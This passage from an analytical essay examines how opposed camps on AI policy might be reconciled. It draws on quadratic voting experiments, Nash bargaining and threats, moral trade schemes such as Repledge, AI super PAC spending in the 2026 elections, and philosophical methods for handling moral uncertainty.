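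In the quadratic group's data, majority rule scored 94% and quadratic voting 98%, averaged over several assumptions about how people use their votes. Quadratic voting let a minority win at least one proposition in 30% of the simulations, but in 31% of those simulations the total score was lower than under majority rule. One reason is that people concentrated their votes too much. Two fifths chose the single heavy vote, when by their own points only 24% should have. In the other group's data, majority rule scored 71% and storable votes 85%. But none of these differences was statistically significant. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, an earlier laboratory study by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that storable votes worked about as well as theory predicts, even though participants didn't use the strategies the prediction assumes.

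*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) tested quadratic voting as a survey method by asking registered US voters about ten policies, including gun checks and the minimum wage. Of the 4,850 people who qualified, about 1,100 completed a standard survey with a seven-point scale, 1,050 spent 100 hypothetical credits on quadratic votes, and 1,050 did both. People using credits revised their answers about five times on average, compared with once on the standard scale. Among those who did both, 13% gave the strongest possible answer on at least eight policies in the standard survey, but only 7% cast three or more votes on that many.

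That drop is partly arithmetic, because a voter with 100 credits can buy at most three votes on each of ten policies. Votes also predicted behaviour, which is more telling. People who bought more votes for a policy were more likely to ask how they could take action on it, whereas the standard scale did not distinguish among strong supporters.

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned 3,551 US adults to a standard scale, the same scale with an extra question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. Respondents then decided how much of a $100 lottery prize they would give, if they won, to groups campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Quadratic votes predicted the donations better than the standard scale did, and the extra question brought a smaller, less consistent improvement. The Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found that quadratic voting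 needs both its limited budget and its quadratic price, because removing either one produced results that were not significantly different from those of a standard scale.

In 2019, the 41 Democrats in Colorado's House also used the method to choose among 60 to 100 spending bills, and nearly every member had probably sponsored at least one of them, according to Adam Rogers in WIRED. They had to decide, for example, whether addressing the opioid crisis mattered more than cutting the cost of health care, according to The Colorado Sun. Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block 'quadratic voting' by legislative Democrats* (2023) reports that each lawmaker got 100 credits to spend on the bills. RadicalxChange, which helped run the first poll, reports in *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* that the poll produced a clear order of priority.

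The practice continued until a Denver judge ruled it illegal in January 2024 (Goodland, *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*). The problem may have been secrecy rather than the price of votes, since RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* describes the legal challenges as being about anonymous polling. It is hard to tell whether the method improved spending without knowing what the lawmakers would have chosen by other means.

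Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tried quadratic voting on the behaviour of an AI model. They showed 114 Americans a model's description of a 2020 presidential debate and asked them to vote on four options for improving it. Some groups used quadratic voting, while in others each vote took the same number of tokens. In some groups everyone had an equal number of tokens, while in others a fifth of the participants held 80% of them. In all four groups, people on average gave the most tokens to making the model provide more specific facts, followed by analysing the speakers' emotions, adding a way for users to give feedback, and changing nothing.

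The voting method therefore made little difference to people's priorities, although participants trusted quadratic voting with equal tokens more. The experiment couldn't show whether opposed commitments cancel, because a model can both give more facts and analyse emotions, so these preferences are compatible. Lalley and Weyl warned in 2018 against using quadratic voting for high-stakes political decisions before more small-scale experiments, and there is still little evidence about its use on questions as divisive as whether to pause AI.

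### Wealth and collusion

If people paid for votes in dollars, the rich would have an advantage. Someone who values a dollar a tenth as much as another voter would buy ten times as many votes when both have the same stake in the outcome. The usual reply is to give everyone the same number of credits that they can spend only on votes. This removes the direct advantage, but according to the Progress.org entry, law professor Richard Hasen objects that credits may still be worth more to wealthy people.

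Equal credits also bring back the problem of scale. With 100 credits, someone who cares only about AI can cast ten votes on it, while someone who cares equally about ten issues can cast about 3.2 votes on each. That is the same ratio as under equal variance, because the budget fixes the sum of each person's squared votes. Lalley and Weyl assume that the community considers its distribution of credits fair, and define the best result as the one worth the most in credits. Quadratic voting can then find that result, but it can't show that a credit means as much to one person as to another. Cavaillé and colleagues similarly point out that two respondents who each spend nine credits on a proposal may not care about it equally.

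Collusion is a more practical danger. Suppose one passionate member of the pro-acceleration camp spends 100 credits on ten votes, and the other 44 members don't vote. If all 45 could divide those credits equally, each would have about 2.2, enough for 1.5 votes, and the camp would cast 67 votes. A pro-caution camp with an equally passionate member who didn't share credits would still cast ten. One person with many accounts can do the same thing. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows that dividing credits among *n* accounts multiplies the votes by √*n*, and notes that Lalley and Weyl's proof requires each person to have only one account.

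Governments can check voters' identities, which anonymous online communities often can't, and a secret ballot makes it hard to enforce a deal over votes. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes Weyl's later work as showing that quadratic voting is "somewhat robust" to certain kinds of collusion and fraud. But it gives people with few credits more influence per credit, so their votes are more useful to a briber. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) finds that quadratic voting may favour bribery for this reason, unless these people also demand a higher price. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that AI agents could make fake accounts cheap to create.

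### Exaggeration and zeal

On an ordinary rating scale, a voter whose real scores are 6 for *fast* and 4 for *pause* can report 10 and 0. Maskin notes that such exaggeration benefits the voter even when there are only two options, whereas voters who rank two options have no reason to lie. Under quadratic voting, someone whose stake justifies three votes can still cast six, but they spend 36 credits instead of 9 and have fewer left for everything else.

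Voters can still be strategic by saving credits on questions that seem settled and spending more on close ones, because the number of votes they buy depends on *p* as well as on their stake. Suppose both camps care equally about AI policy, but the pro-caution camp thinks each vote is twice as likely to matter. It will buy twice as many votes and win easily, so equal stakes cancel only if the two camps also agree about how close the contest is.

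A deeper objection is that zeal is poor evidence of what people have at stake. A patient whose life depends on an AI-designed drug may not know that the drug is possible, while someone who has argued about AI online for a year may spend every credit on the issue even though no policy would affect them much. Supporters can rightly reply that every voting method relies on what people know and choose to express, and that quadratic voting at least requires a sacrifice. But the survey tests compare votes with donations and requests for information, which also measure zeal. Cavaillé and colleagues define intensity as readiness to take costly action. Their results are good evidence that quadratic voting identifies people who will act, but they don't show whether those people have the most to gain or lose.

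*Toward Web 4.0* describes work by Benhaim and colleagues on votes where everyone wants the same thing but some people know more about which option will achieve it. Because quadratic voting charges more for each extra vote, it can lead the better-informed voters to abstain, and it then does worse than a system where every vote has the same price.

Mistaken beliefs can also give people large stakes. In the earlier example, everyone valued a catastrophe at −20. A voter who puts the risk at 1% then has a stake of 0.79 in going faster, while a voter who puts it at 20% has a stake of 3.2 in going slower and buys about four times as many votes. Someone certain of catastrophe buys 25 times as many votes as the voter at 1%. If two camps of equal size hold the 1% and 20% estimates, quadratic voting gives the same answer as averaging the estimates. But the 20% estimate would have just as much influence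 if it came from a hoax. Raising the price of votes for everyone would not change the ratio between the two camps' votes.

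## Bargaining and trade between opposed camps

Two camps that keep voting against each other could negotiate instead. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) proposes something like this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. John would align AGI to a process that responds to every person's entire set of values, an idea called **Deep Democracy**. Majority rule can let 51% of voters get their way on everything, but under Deep Democracy a value that only a few people hold would still shape the future a little, and more if they cared about it more.

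John mentions quadratic voting and bargaining as attempts at this ideal but doesn't settle on a procedure. The discussion after the post focused on bargaining. It included the claim that if some people want to minimise animal suffering and others want just as strongly to maximise it, their values cancel and no trade can help both. But few conflicting values are exact opposites. For example, people who want to spread nature as widely as possible clash with people who worry about wild animal suffering, yet both might accept nature without sentient animals, or with some form of care for them.

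### Why exact opposites have nothing to trade

The mathematician John Nash published the standard theory of such deals in 1950. It starts from each party's utility for every possible deal and from a **disagreement point**, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Nobody has to accept less than that. Among the deals that remain, the **Nash bargaining solution** is the one with the largest product of gains:

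(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' utilities from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they fail to agree. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: no other deal is better for both parties, parties in symmetrical positions gain equally, changing the scale of one party's utilities doesn't change the deal chosen, and neither does removing deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen.

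The condition about scales means that nobody has to decide whether a point means the same in both camps, which is a problem for both quadratic voting and adding up utilities. If one camp multiplies all its scores by ten, every product becomes ten times as large and the same deal wins. A camp therefore gains nothing by claiming to care ten times as much about everything, though it can still gain by lying about which things it cares about most.

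Suppose the camps have mirror-image utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, *fast* and *pause* are the only options, and failed talks lead to a coin toss between them. Without a deal, each camp has an expected utility of 0.5. Any deal that raises the pro-acceleration camp to 0.6 lowers the pro-caution camp to 0.4, so the pro-caution camp refuses it. The only deals both camps will accept give each of them 0.5, the same as no deal.

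Opposed values therefore do cancel in bargaining, but the camps then get whatever they would have got without negotiating, whereas in an election the ten uncommitted voters decide once the reversed ballots cancel.

Even camps with exactly opposite preferences can gain from a deal if failing to agree is bad for both. For example, failed talks might lead to years of lawsuits that each camp considers as bad as losing outright. Both camps then start at 0, and the Nash solution is an even lottery between *fast* and *pause*. Some versions of the rule also account for group size by raising each group's gain to the power of its share of the population. If the ten uncommitted voters joined the side that prefers *fast*, *fast* would get a 55% chance, as in the weighted lottery that some philosophers favour for deciding whom to rescue.

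### Trading across issues

The camps have much more to gain when they disagree about several issues and care about them to different degrees. Suppose they disagree on two issues. The first is whether regulators should approve AI-designed medicines more quickly, which is worth 4 points to the pro-acceleration camp and 1 point to the pro-caution camp. The second is whether developers of the most powerful models should have to pass safety tests, which is worth 1 point to the pro-acceleration camp and 4 points to the pro-caution camp. A camp gains an issue's points if it wins, loses them if it loses, and gets zero from an even split.

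| Result | Pro-acceleration camp | Pro-caution camp |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-acceleration camp wins both issues | +5 | −5 |
| Pro-caution camp wins both issues | −5 | +5 |
| Even split on both issues | 0 | 0 |
| Each camp wins its major issue | +3 | +3 |
| Each camp wins its minor issue | −3 | −3 |

If each camp concedes its minor issue, both get +3. A government that let their votes cancel one issue at a time could leave both at 0, because the camps are exact opposites on either issue alone. They stop being exact opposites only when the issues are decided together, because both then prefer winning their major issues to an even split. Quadratic voting would also give both camps +3, without negotiation, since each camp would buy four times as many votes as the other on its major issue.

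The gains shrink quickly if the camps have similar priorities. Suppose both camps assign 4 points of importance to the medicines, while the pro-acceleration camp assigns 1 point to the safety tests and the pro-caution camp assigns 2. The Nash solution then gives the pro-caution camp its safety tests and the pro-acceleration camp a 69% chance of winning on medicines, and each camp gains only half a point.

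People with similar values may have less to trade than people with different ones, which the research organisation Forethought describes as a possible "narcissism of small differences". In an example from its *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Although Annie and Bob seem to have more in common, each can probably make a better trade with Claudia, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods. The AI camps may be in Annie and Bob's position if both care most about how quickly a few companies build the most powerful models.

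Forethought calls something that satisfies two different values at once a hybrid good. Its example is a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, which satisfies people who value only happiness as well as people who value wisdom. An AI system that made safety research much faster might be a hybrid good for the two camps. But Forethought doubts that many such goods exist for people who always want more resources for one very specific purpose, because the best way to serve one such purpose is unlikely to be close to the best way to serve another.

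A deal between the camps can also harm people outside it. The ten uncommitted voters might dislike both quick approval of medicines and compulsory safety tests, but they have no part in the trade. Ord accepts that trades between people with different moral views can make things worse in the view of outsiders, but thinks the harm is very unlikely to exceed the benefits if people of all views make such trades. This is less reassuring when only two large camps are trading.

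### How much depends on the default

An example from the discussion of John's post shows how sensitive the Nash solution is to the disagreement point. Two groups choose between options A and B. Compared with the status quo, A is worth 2 to the first group and 10 to the second, and B is worth 4 and 6. The products are 20 and 24, so B wins.

The result changes if gains are measured from the worst possible outcome instead of the status quo. The first group cares about suffering everywhere, so it rates that outcome 10,000 points below the status quo. The second group cares only about what happens nearby, so it rates the same outcome 2 points below. Option A is then worth 10,002 points to the first group and 12 to the second, and B is worth 10,004 and 8. The products are about 120,000 and 80,000, so A wins, although neither group's preferences have changed.

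This is because how much a product changes depends on the proportional changes in its factors. Moving from A to B doubles the first group's gain and cuts the second group's by 40% when gains are measured from the status quo. When they are measured from the worst outcome, the same move raises the first group's gain by only 0.02% and cuts the second group's by a third. A group that dreads disagreement therefore has little bargaining power. If the pro-caution camp believes that failed talks would lead to an unrestricted race and perhaps human extinction, it has reason to accept even very weak safety conditions, and its opponents have no reason to offer strong ones.

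A group that likes the default is in the opposite position. The next table covers the case where both camps score *conditional* at 0.7 and a deal can be a lottery.

| What happens without a deal | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| *Fast* | *fast* |
| *Pause* | *pause* |
| An even chance of *fast* or *pause* | *conditional* |
| An 80% chance of *fast*, otherwise *pause* | *fast* with a 52% chance, otherwise *conditional* |

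In the top two rows, one camp already has its first choice and can refuse any other option. The compromise that both camps rate highly wins outright only if neither camp expects to do much better by walking away.

Defaults other than current law have problems too. When the parties are dividing a budget, the default could be that each spends an equal share alone. People who applied Nash bargaining to competing moral outlooks found that few deals may then be better for everyone. A neutral starting point of zero produces more compromises, but some parties would rather spend their share alone than accept them.

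Large numbers make this worse. If all hundred voters bargain as individuals, each has a veto, as under a unanimity rule. A government could ignore stubborn minorities, but some people would then do worse by taking part than by staying out. One of the main attractions of bargaining is that it is supposed to prevent this.

### Whether people prefer sums or products

When a government adds up scores, one group's gain can cancel another's loss. Multiplying the groups' gains prevents this, because the product is zero if a deal leaves any group no better off than it would be without one, however much the others gain.

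In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which method people find more intuitive. They asked American adults to imagine that the local health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and to choose the best compromise. In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit by the following amounts.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
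|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum and proposal three the highest product. In scenarios like this, where the two methods lead to different choices, participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the highest product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the highest sum in 37. Other participants also saw charts, some showing the sums as areas and some showing the products as volumes. Depending on the charts, they chose the proposal with the highest product in 145 to 165 of 216 answers and the one with the highest sum in 24 to 38. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that helps the worst-off group as much as possible, and to sums with a penalty for inequality.

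This is fairly strong evidence that people don't want big gains for two groups to make up for leaving a third with almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about opposed camps, because every proposal helped every group at least slightly. People might judge differently when every option makes someone lose. All the participants also lived in the United States.

The scenarios also left out the disagreement point. If failing to agree would make visits $100 more expensive for everyone, each gain in the table would be $100 larger. Proposal two would then have the higher product, by about 4.1 million to 3.4 million. We can't tell whether participants would then have changed their answers or just liked the equal split.

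In practice, the two methods often agree. Moore and colleagues applied both to existing collections of moral judgments. The methods gave different answers in 15% of cases from a data set of everyday dilemmas, but in only 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

### Threats

Because a bargain depends on what would happen without one, a party can gain by making disagreement worse for the other side. Say Alice and Bob are dividing 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. But suppose Alice commits to an action that would take 6 points from Bob and 1 from herself if there is no deal. Alice now starts from −1 and Bob from −6, and equal gains from there leave Alice with 7.5 and Bob with 2.5, half his earlier share, without Alice carrying out the threat.

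In a nastier example from Forethought, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, which isn't the case with ordinary trade. If harms matter more than benefits of the same size, carrying out even a few threats could undo much of the good that bargaining does. Forethought also notes that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so may lose the most to people who do. A law against threats might help, but Forethought isn't confident that everyone would agree to one or that it would last.

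One partial remedy is to define the disagreement point as what each party would do for reasons other than bargaining leverage. The pro-caution camp would campaign against *fast* even if nobody offered it anything to stop, so its campaign belongs in the disagreement point. Alice has no reason to mistreat animals except to put pressure on Bob, so her threat doesn't belong there. But motives are hard to check, and a party that wants to extort something will claim to have other reasons.

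Real negotiators don't follow this rule. In a model that Sákovics helped develop, the agreement depends on how open conflict between the parties would end, so power affects the result even if they never fight. That may describe politics well, but it gives the weaker side no reason to consider the result fair.

Political money can also work as a threat, influencing legislators it is never used against. According to Sledge, the recent wave of corporate super PACs copied a cryptocurrency committee that built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted regulation, and gave money to allies in both parties.

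### Paying to cancel each other out

Rebecca and Christopher, the colleagues in Ord's example, can both gain by giving to Oxfam instead because their views are exactly opposed only on gun control. Ord calls this **moral trade**, meaning trade made possible by people's different moral views.

They don't have to be planning to give equal amounts. If Christopher meant to give $10,000, they could each redirect $1,000 and he could still give the other $9,000 to gun control. They don't have to agree on how well the campaigns work either. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, then giving $1,000 to each side is worth as much to each of them as giving $500 to their own side alone. So they should both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

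Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Christopher can use receipts to prove that he gave $1,000 to Oxfam, but not that he would otherwise have given it to gun control. Someone with no interest in guns could pretend to be a donor to change where Rebecca's money goes. Paying people to stop doing something can also encourage them to start. Ord's example is a person who starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

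Eric Zolt and Jonathan DiBenedetto tried to organise trades between political donors through a website, Repledge, for the 2012 US presidential election. Under the plan described in Nonprofit Quarterly (2012), if Barack Obama's supporters pledged $60,000 and Mitt Romney's pledged $50,000, charities would get $100,000 and Obama's campaign would get the remaining $10,000. But the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign money, split 3–3 on whether this was legal, and the site closed before any trades took place. The FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015) later permitted a similar platform.

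The potential gains are large. *Getting money out of politics and into charity*, a later, similar proposal, puts spending on the 2016 US elections at $7 billion and estimates that redirecting 0.1% of it to effective charities would have saved a few thousand lives.

However, *Thoughts on the double impact project*, which discusses another such scheme, points out that people who care more about charity than politics have a reason to join whichever side has pledged less. In the Repledge example, a person with no interest in the election could pledge $1,000 to Romney. The site would match it with $1,000 from Obama's surplus, so charities would get $2,000 instead of $1,000. Obama's campaign would lose $1,000, but Romney's would lose nothing, because this donor was never going to support it. The pledges would therefore not cancel out in the election, and Obama's supporters would be right to feel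 cheated.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

The rival AI networks could not have used a scheme of this kind to cancel most of their spending in the 2026 elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*. Donations offset each other only if they pay for opposite results in the same contest, and most of this money didn't.

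The biggest exception was the June primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. (Rogelberg's figure of $19 million for Bores covers pro-safety committees in general.) At most, about $8.1 million on each side offset the other, for a total of $16.2 million, or roughly a fifth of all the spending. Under Repledge's rules, that money would have gone to charities, and Bores would still have had nearly $7 million of support.

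Even these sums may not have had equal and opposite effects. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores became nationally known as an underdog fighting the technology industry when Leading the Future attacked him, and that groups partly funded by Anthropic then came to his aid. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If so, some of the money spent against Bores may have helped his cause rather than offsetting the money spent for him.

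The order of events also matters for a trade. If much of Public First's spending was a response to the attacks, Leading the Future could have prevented it by holding back, without any formal deal. But a side that knows its opponents will respond could also exploit this by announcing a campaign it doesn't much want to run, then offering to call it off in return for something else.

There was less spending to cancel out in the general election, because Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million on safe seats, where money may earn goodwill but doesn't offset anything. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", so her closeness to the industry may have been a weakness that advertising couldn't fix.

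Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, according to the tally in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres contributed to their victories. A swing towards one party could have beaten the candidates of both networks, so these defeats are poor evidence that the networks cancelled each other out.

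*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines the spending of the cryptocurrency and AI industries. In the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, their committees had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Some of that $74.7 million may have narrowed a defeat, but the totals don't show by how much, or how much of the effect came from AI committees.

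Both networks might do better by trading across issues. Leading the Future wants one set of national rules that overrides state laws. If it cares more about that than about keeping the rules light, and Public First cares more about strong rules than about which level of government makes them, a strict national law could suit both better than another round of advertising. Each would concede the issue it cares less about. But the networks may not have those priorities, and each has a reason to hide its real ones while it negotiates.

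A deal like this would also be between donors rather than voters. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the elections, and argues that this much money drowns out everyone else. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Those people would have no part in the negotiations, and a bargain that satisfied both networks could leave them worse off than a standoff.

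## Opposed moral theories within one decision-maker

One person can be as divided over values as an electorate. Suppose a minister has to choose alone among *fast*, *conditional* and *pause*. The minister knows what each policy would lead to, including that *fast* would lead to the most future lives, but doesn't know which moral theory is true. According to one theory, every extra future life makes the world better. According to a second, every extra life makes the world worse by the same amount. A third gives no weight to the number of lives and mildly favours *conditional* because the government promised it.

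The minister's **credence** in a theory is the probability they assign to it. An option's **choiceworthiness** is how good it is according to a given theory.

| Theory | Credence | *fast* | *conditional* | *pause* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-acceleration | 40% | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Pro-caution | 40% | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Moderate | 20% | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The first two theories are exact opposites, because their scores for each policy add up to zero. If these two theories cancel out, the minister will follow the theory they consider least likely.

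### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, has this result. The minister multiplies each theory's score for a policy by their credence in the theory, adds up the products, and picks the policy with the highest total. *Fast* gets 0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, which is 0. *Pause* also gets 0, and *conditional* wins with 0.2 × 1, or 0.2.

The main argument for this method is that it treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain should weigh the nuisance of carrying a coat against the chance of getting wet, and it would be odd to need a completely different rule for moral uncertainty.

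But the moderate theory determines the choice only because the other two almost cancel out. If the minister had 41% credence in the pro-acceleration theory and 39% in the pro-caution theory, *fast* would tie with *conditional*. If the pro-caution theory's scores were just over 5% larger, *pause* would win. The minister therefore needs to know how a point in one theory compares with a point in another, and many philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense.

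In a standard example that Lloyd discusses in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a policy raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halves average happiness. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, favor the policy, while average utilitarians, who want the highest average, oppose it. If a unit of total happiness matters as much to the first group as a unit of average happiness does to the second, the policy matters 12 billion times more to the first group. Making a unit of average happiness count for far more avoids this, but then a tiny fall in the average matters vastly more than a billion extra people. Lloyd concludes that no exchange rate between the two units is plausible in every case.

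Defenders of comparison reply that some cases look easy. If two versions of utilitarianism differ only about whether animals count, saving a human life seems to be worth the same in both. The minister's opposed theories also look easy to compare, since they differ only about whether an extra life is good or bad. Lloyd isn't persuaded by the animal example, because a theory that also counts animals arguably gives humans less weight. The minister could similarly ask why an extra life should be exactly as bad in one theory as it is good in the other, rather than twice as bad.

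Another objection is that a theory with enormous stakes can determine the decision even when the decision-maker gives it little credence. Suppose the minister moves one percentage point of credence from the moderate theory to a new theory that scores *pause* 100 and the other policies 0. *Pause* now gets 1 point and *conditional* gets 0.19, so a theory the minister is 99% sure is false determines the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine someone who is almost certain that insects feel nothing but devotes nearly all their time and money to insects because about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any moment.

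Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't sure it is a mistake. Nick Beckstead has argued that every way of avoiding it has a serious drawback, because either some tiny reductions in probability outweigh any increase in the prize, however large, or preferences can be circular.

### Following the most probable theory

The minister could avoid both problems by acting on whichever theory they consider most likely, a method called My Favourite Theory. It is easy to apply and doesn't require comparing one theory's points with another's. In this case it leaves *fast* and *pause* tied and rules out *conditional*, so the moderate theory has no influence. If the minister becomes slightly more confident in one of the opposed theories, that theory alone determines the choice.

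The result also depends on how the minister counts theories. Suppose the minister notices that the pro-acceleration theory has two versions, which agree about AI policy but differ about promises, and gives each version 20%. The pro-caution theory is now the favourite and *pause* wins, although the minister is no more confident in that theory than before. Gustafsson and Torpman, who defend a form of My Favourite Theory, propose a rule for when two views count as the same theory. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, think the rule has its own problems.

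A similar method, My Favourite Option, picks the option that is most likely to be right. Splitting a theory doesn't change the result, because both versions support *fast*, which still has a 40% chance of being right. But *fast* and *pause* still tie, and the method still doesn't account for how much is at stake. Lloyd gives an example in which a 51% theory scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and −10, and a 49% theory scores them −10, 9 and 10. Both favourite-based methods pick A, although B is nearly the best option under both theories and A is terrible under one of them. Expected choiceworthiness favours B, which scores 9, over A, which scores 0.2.

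### Giving theories an equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, keep expected choiceworthiness but first put the theories on a common scale. Their preferred method, variance voting, rescales the theories so that all their scores have the same variance, as the earlier method for comparing people does. They aim for a "principle of equal say", under which theories with equal credence have equal influence.

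Exact opposites always cancel under this method if the minister gives them equal credence. Reversing the sign of every score leaves the variance unchanged, so the two theories' rescaled scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. Exact opposites may not cancel under other rescaling methods. For example, if the minister equalised the distance between each theory's best score and its average, a theory with a few disastrous options and many good ones would get larger scores than its opposite.

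Equalising the distance between each theory's best and worst scores treats opposed theories alike, but it can give too much weight to theories that sort everything into two categories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian theory's scores range from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. If the two theories' ranges are made equal, lying is as bad in the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are in the first. Sophie should then tell a murderer the truth about where her family is, even though she is 99% sure that lying is right.

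The minister also has to decide which options to include when calculating the variance. If they include only the three AI policies, rescaling turns the moderate theory's mild, one-point preference into the strongest of the three, with a gap of 2.1. Each opposed theory's preference for its favourite over *conditional* becomes 1.2. *Conditional* then wins until the minister's credences reach about 57% for one opposed theory and 23% for the other. Without rescaling, 41% and 39% were enough for a tie.

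Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the winner. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah is choosing among charity projects and is unsure whether animals matter.

| Project | If animals count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

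If Abdullah gives the two theories equal credence and considers only the first three projects, disease eradication wins after rescaling. But including the rat experiments greatly increases the variance of the first theory's scores, so rescaling shrinks the differences among its other scores and cash wins narrowly. Abdullah could avoid this by excluding any option that is worse than another according to every theory.

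MacAskill and colleagues instead prefer to equalise variance across all the decisions a person might face. The moderate theory's preference about AI policy could then stay mild if other choices, such as whether to lie, matter more under that theory. This approach also avoids the circular recommendations that can arise from any method that rescales theories separately for each decision. But nobody can list every decision they might face, let alone score all the options. MacAskill and colleagues answer that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not offering a procedure for making it. That is a fair defence of their view, but it doesn't help the minister much.

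A critic might also question whether theories deserve an equal say, since a moral theory can't be treated unfairly the way a person can. If AI policy matters far more according to one theory than another, perhaps the minister should accept that difference. MacAskill and colleagues disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, but they think it can still limit fanaticism, or provide a workable scale if there is no true one.

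### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord develop the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The minister's parliament has 40 pro-acceleration delegates, 40 pro-caution delegates and 20 moderates. Delegates can propose compromises or trade votes across issues. They then vote in the belief that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

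Any vote for an option seems to give it a chance of winning the supposed lottery, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with small minorities. The winner is actually decided by counting votes at the end, so an option with very little support can't win by luck. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord point out that the minister can stipulate that the imaginary politicians don't notice it.

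If the minister's delegates make no deals, *fast* and *pause* tie with 40 votes each. But a pro-acceleration delegate and a pro-caution delegate could agree to switch to *conditional* together. This would lower the apparent chances of *fast* and *pause* by one percentage point each, so neither delegate would gain or lose by their own theory's scores. The moderates would gain, so they could offer both delegates a small favour on some other issue. If all 40 pairs accepted, *conditional* would win unanimously.

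The moderates could instead trade their votes to the pro-acceleration delegates, whose expected score would rise from 0 to 2, while the moderates' would fall by only 0.2. The pro-caution delegates stand to lose as much as their opponents would gain, so they should be willing to offer as much for those votes. Newberry and Ord describe the moral parliament as a family of methods and don't specify the negotiations in enough detail to determine which deal the delegates would make.

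Newberry and Ord's best argument for the parliament is that it finds compromises. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. My Favourite Theory recommends the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. My Favourite Option recommends the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably agree on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably give the same result, but they think it is generally bad at finding compromises and tends to favour options that are very good according to one theory and very bad according to another.

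This advantage disappears for exact opposites. Like opposed camps, they need other issues that they care about to different degrees.

It then matters how many issues the parliament considers at once. If it takes them one at a time, it can make a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Considering every decision in the minister's life together would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about which decisions to group. They also admit that the parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as voters can in Condorcet's paradox. They think this is almost unavoidable for a method that resists fanaticism, because of the choice Beckstead describes.

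### Theories that bargain

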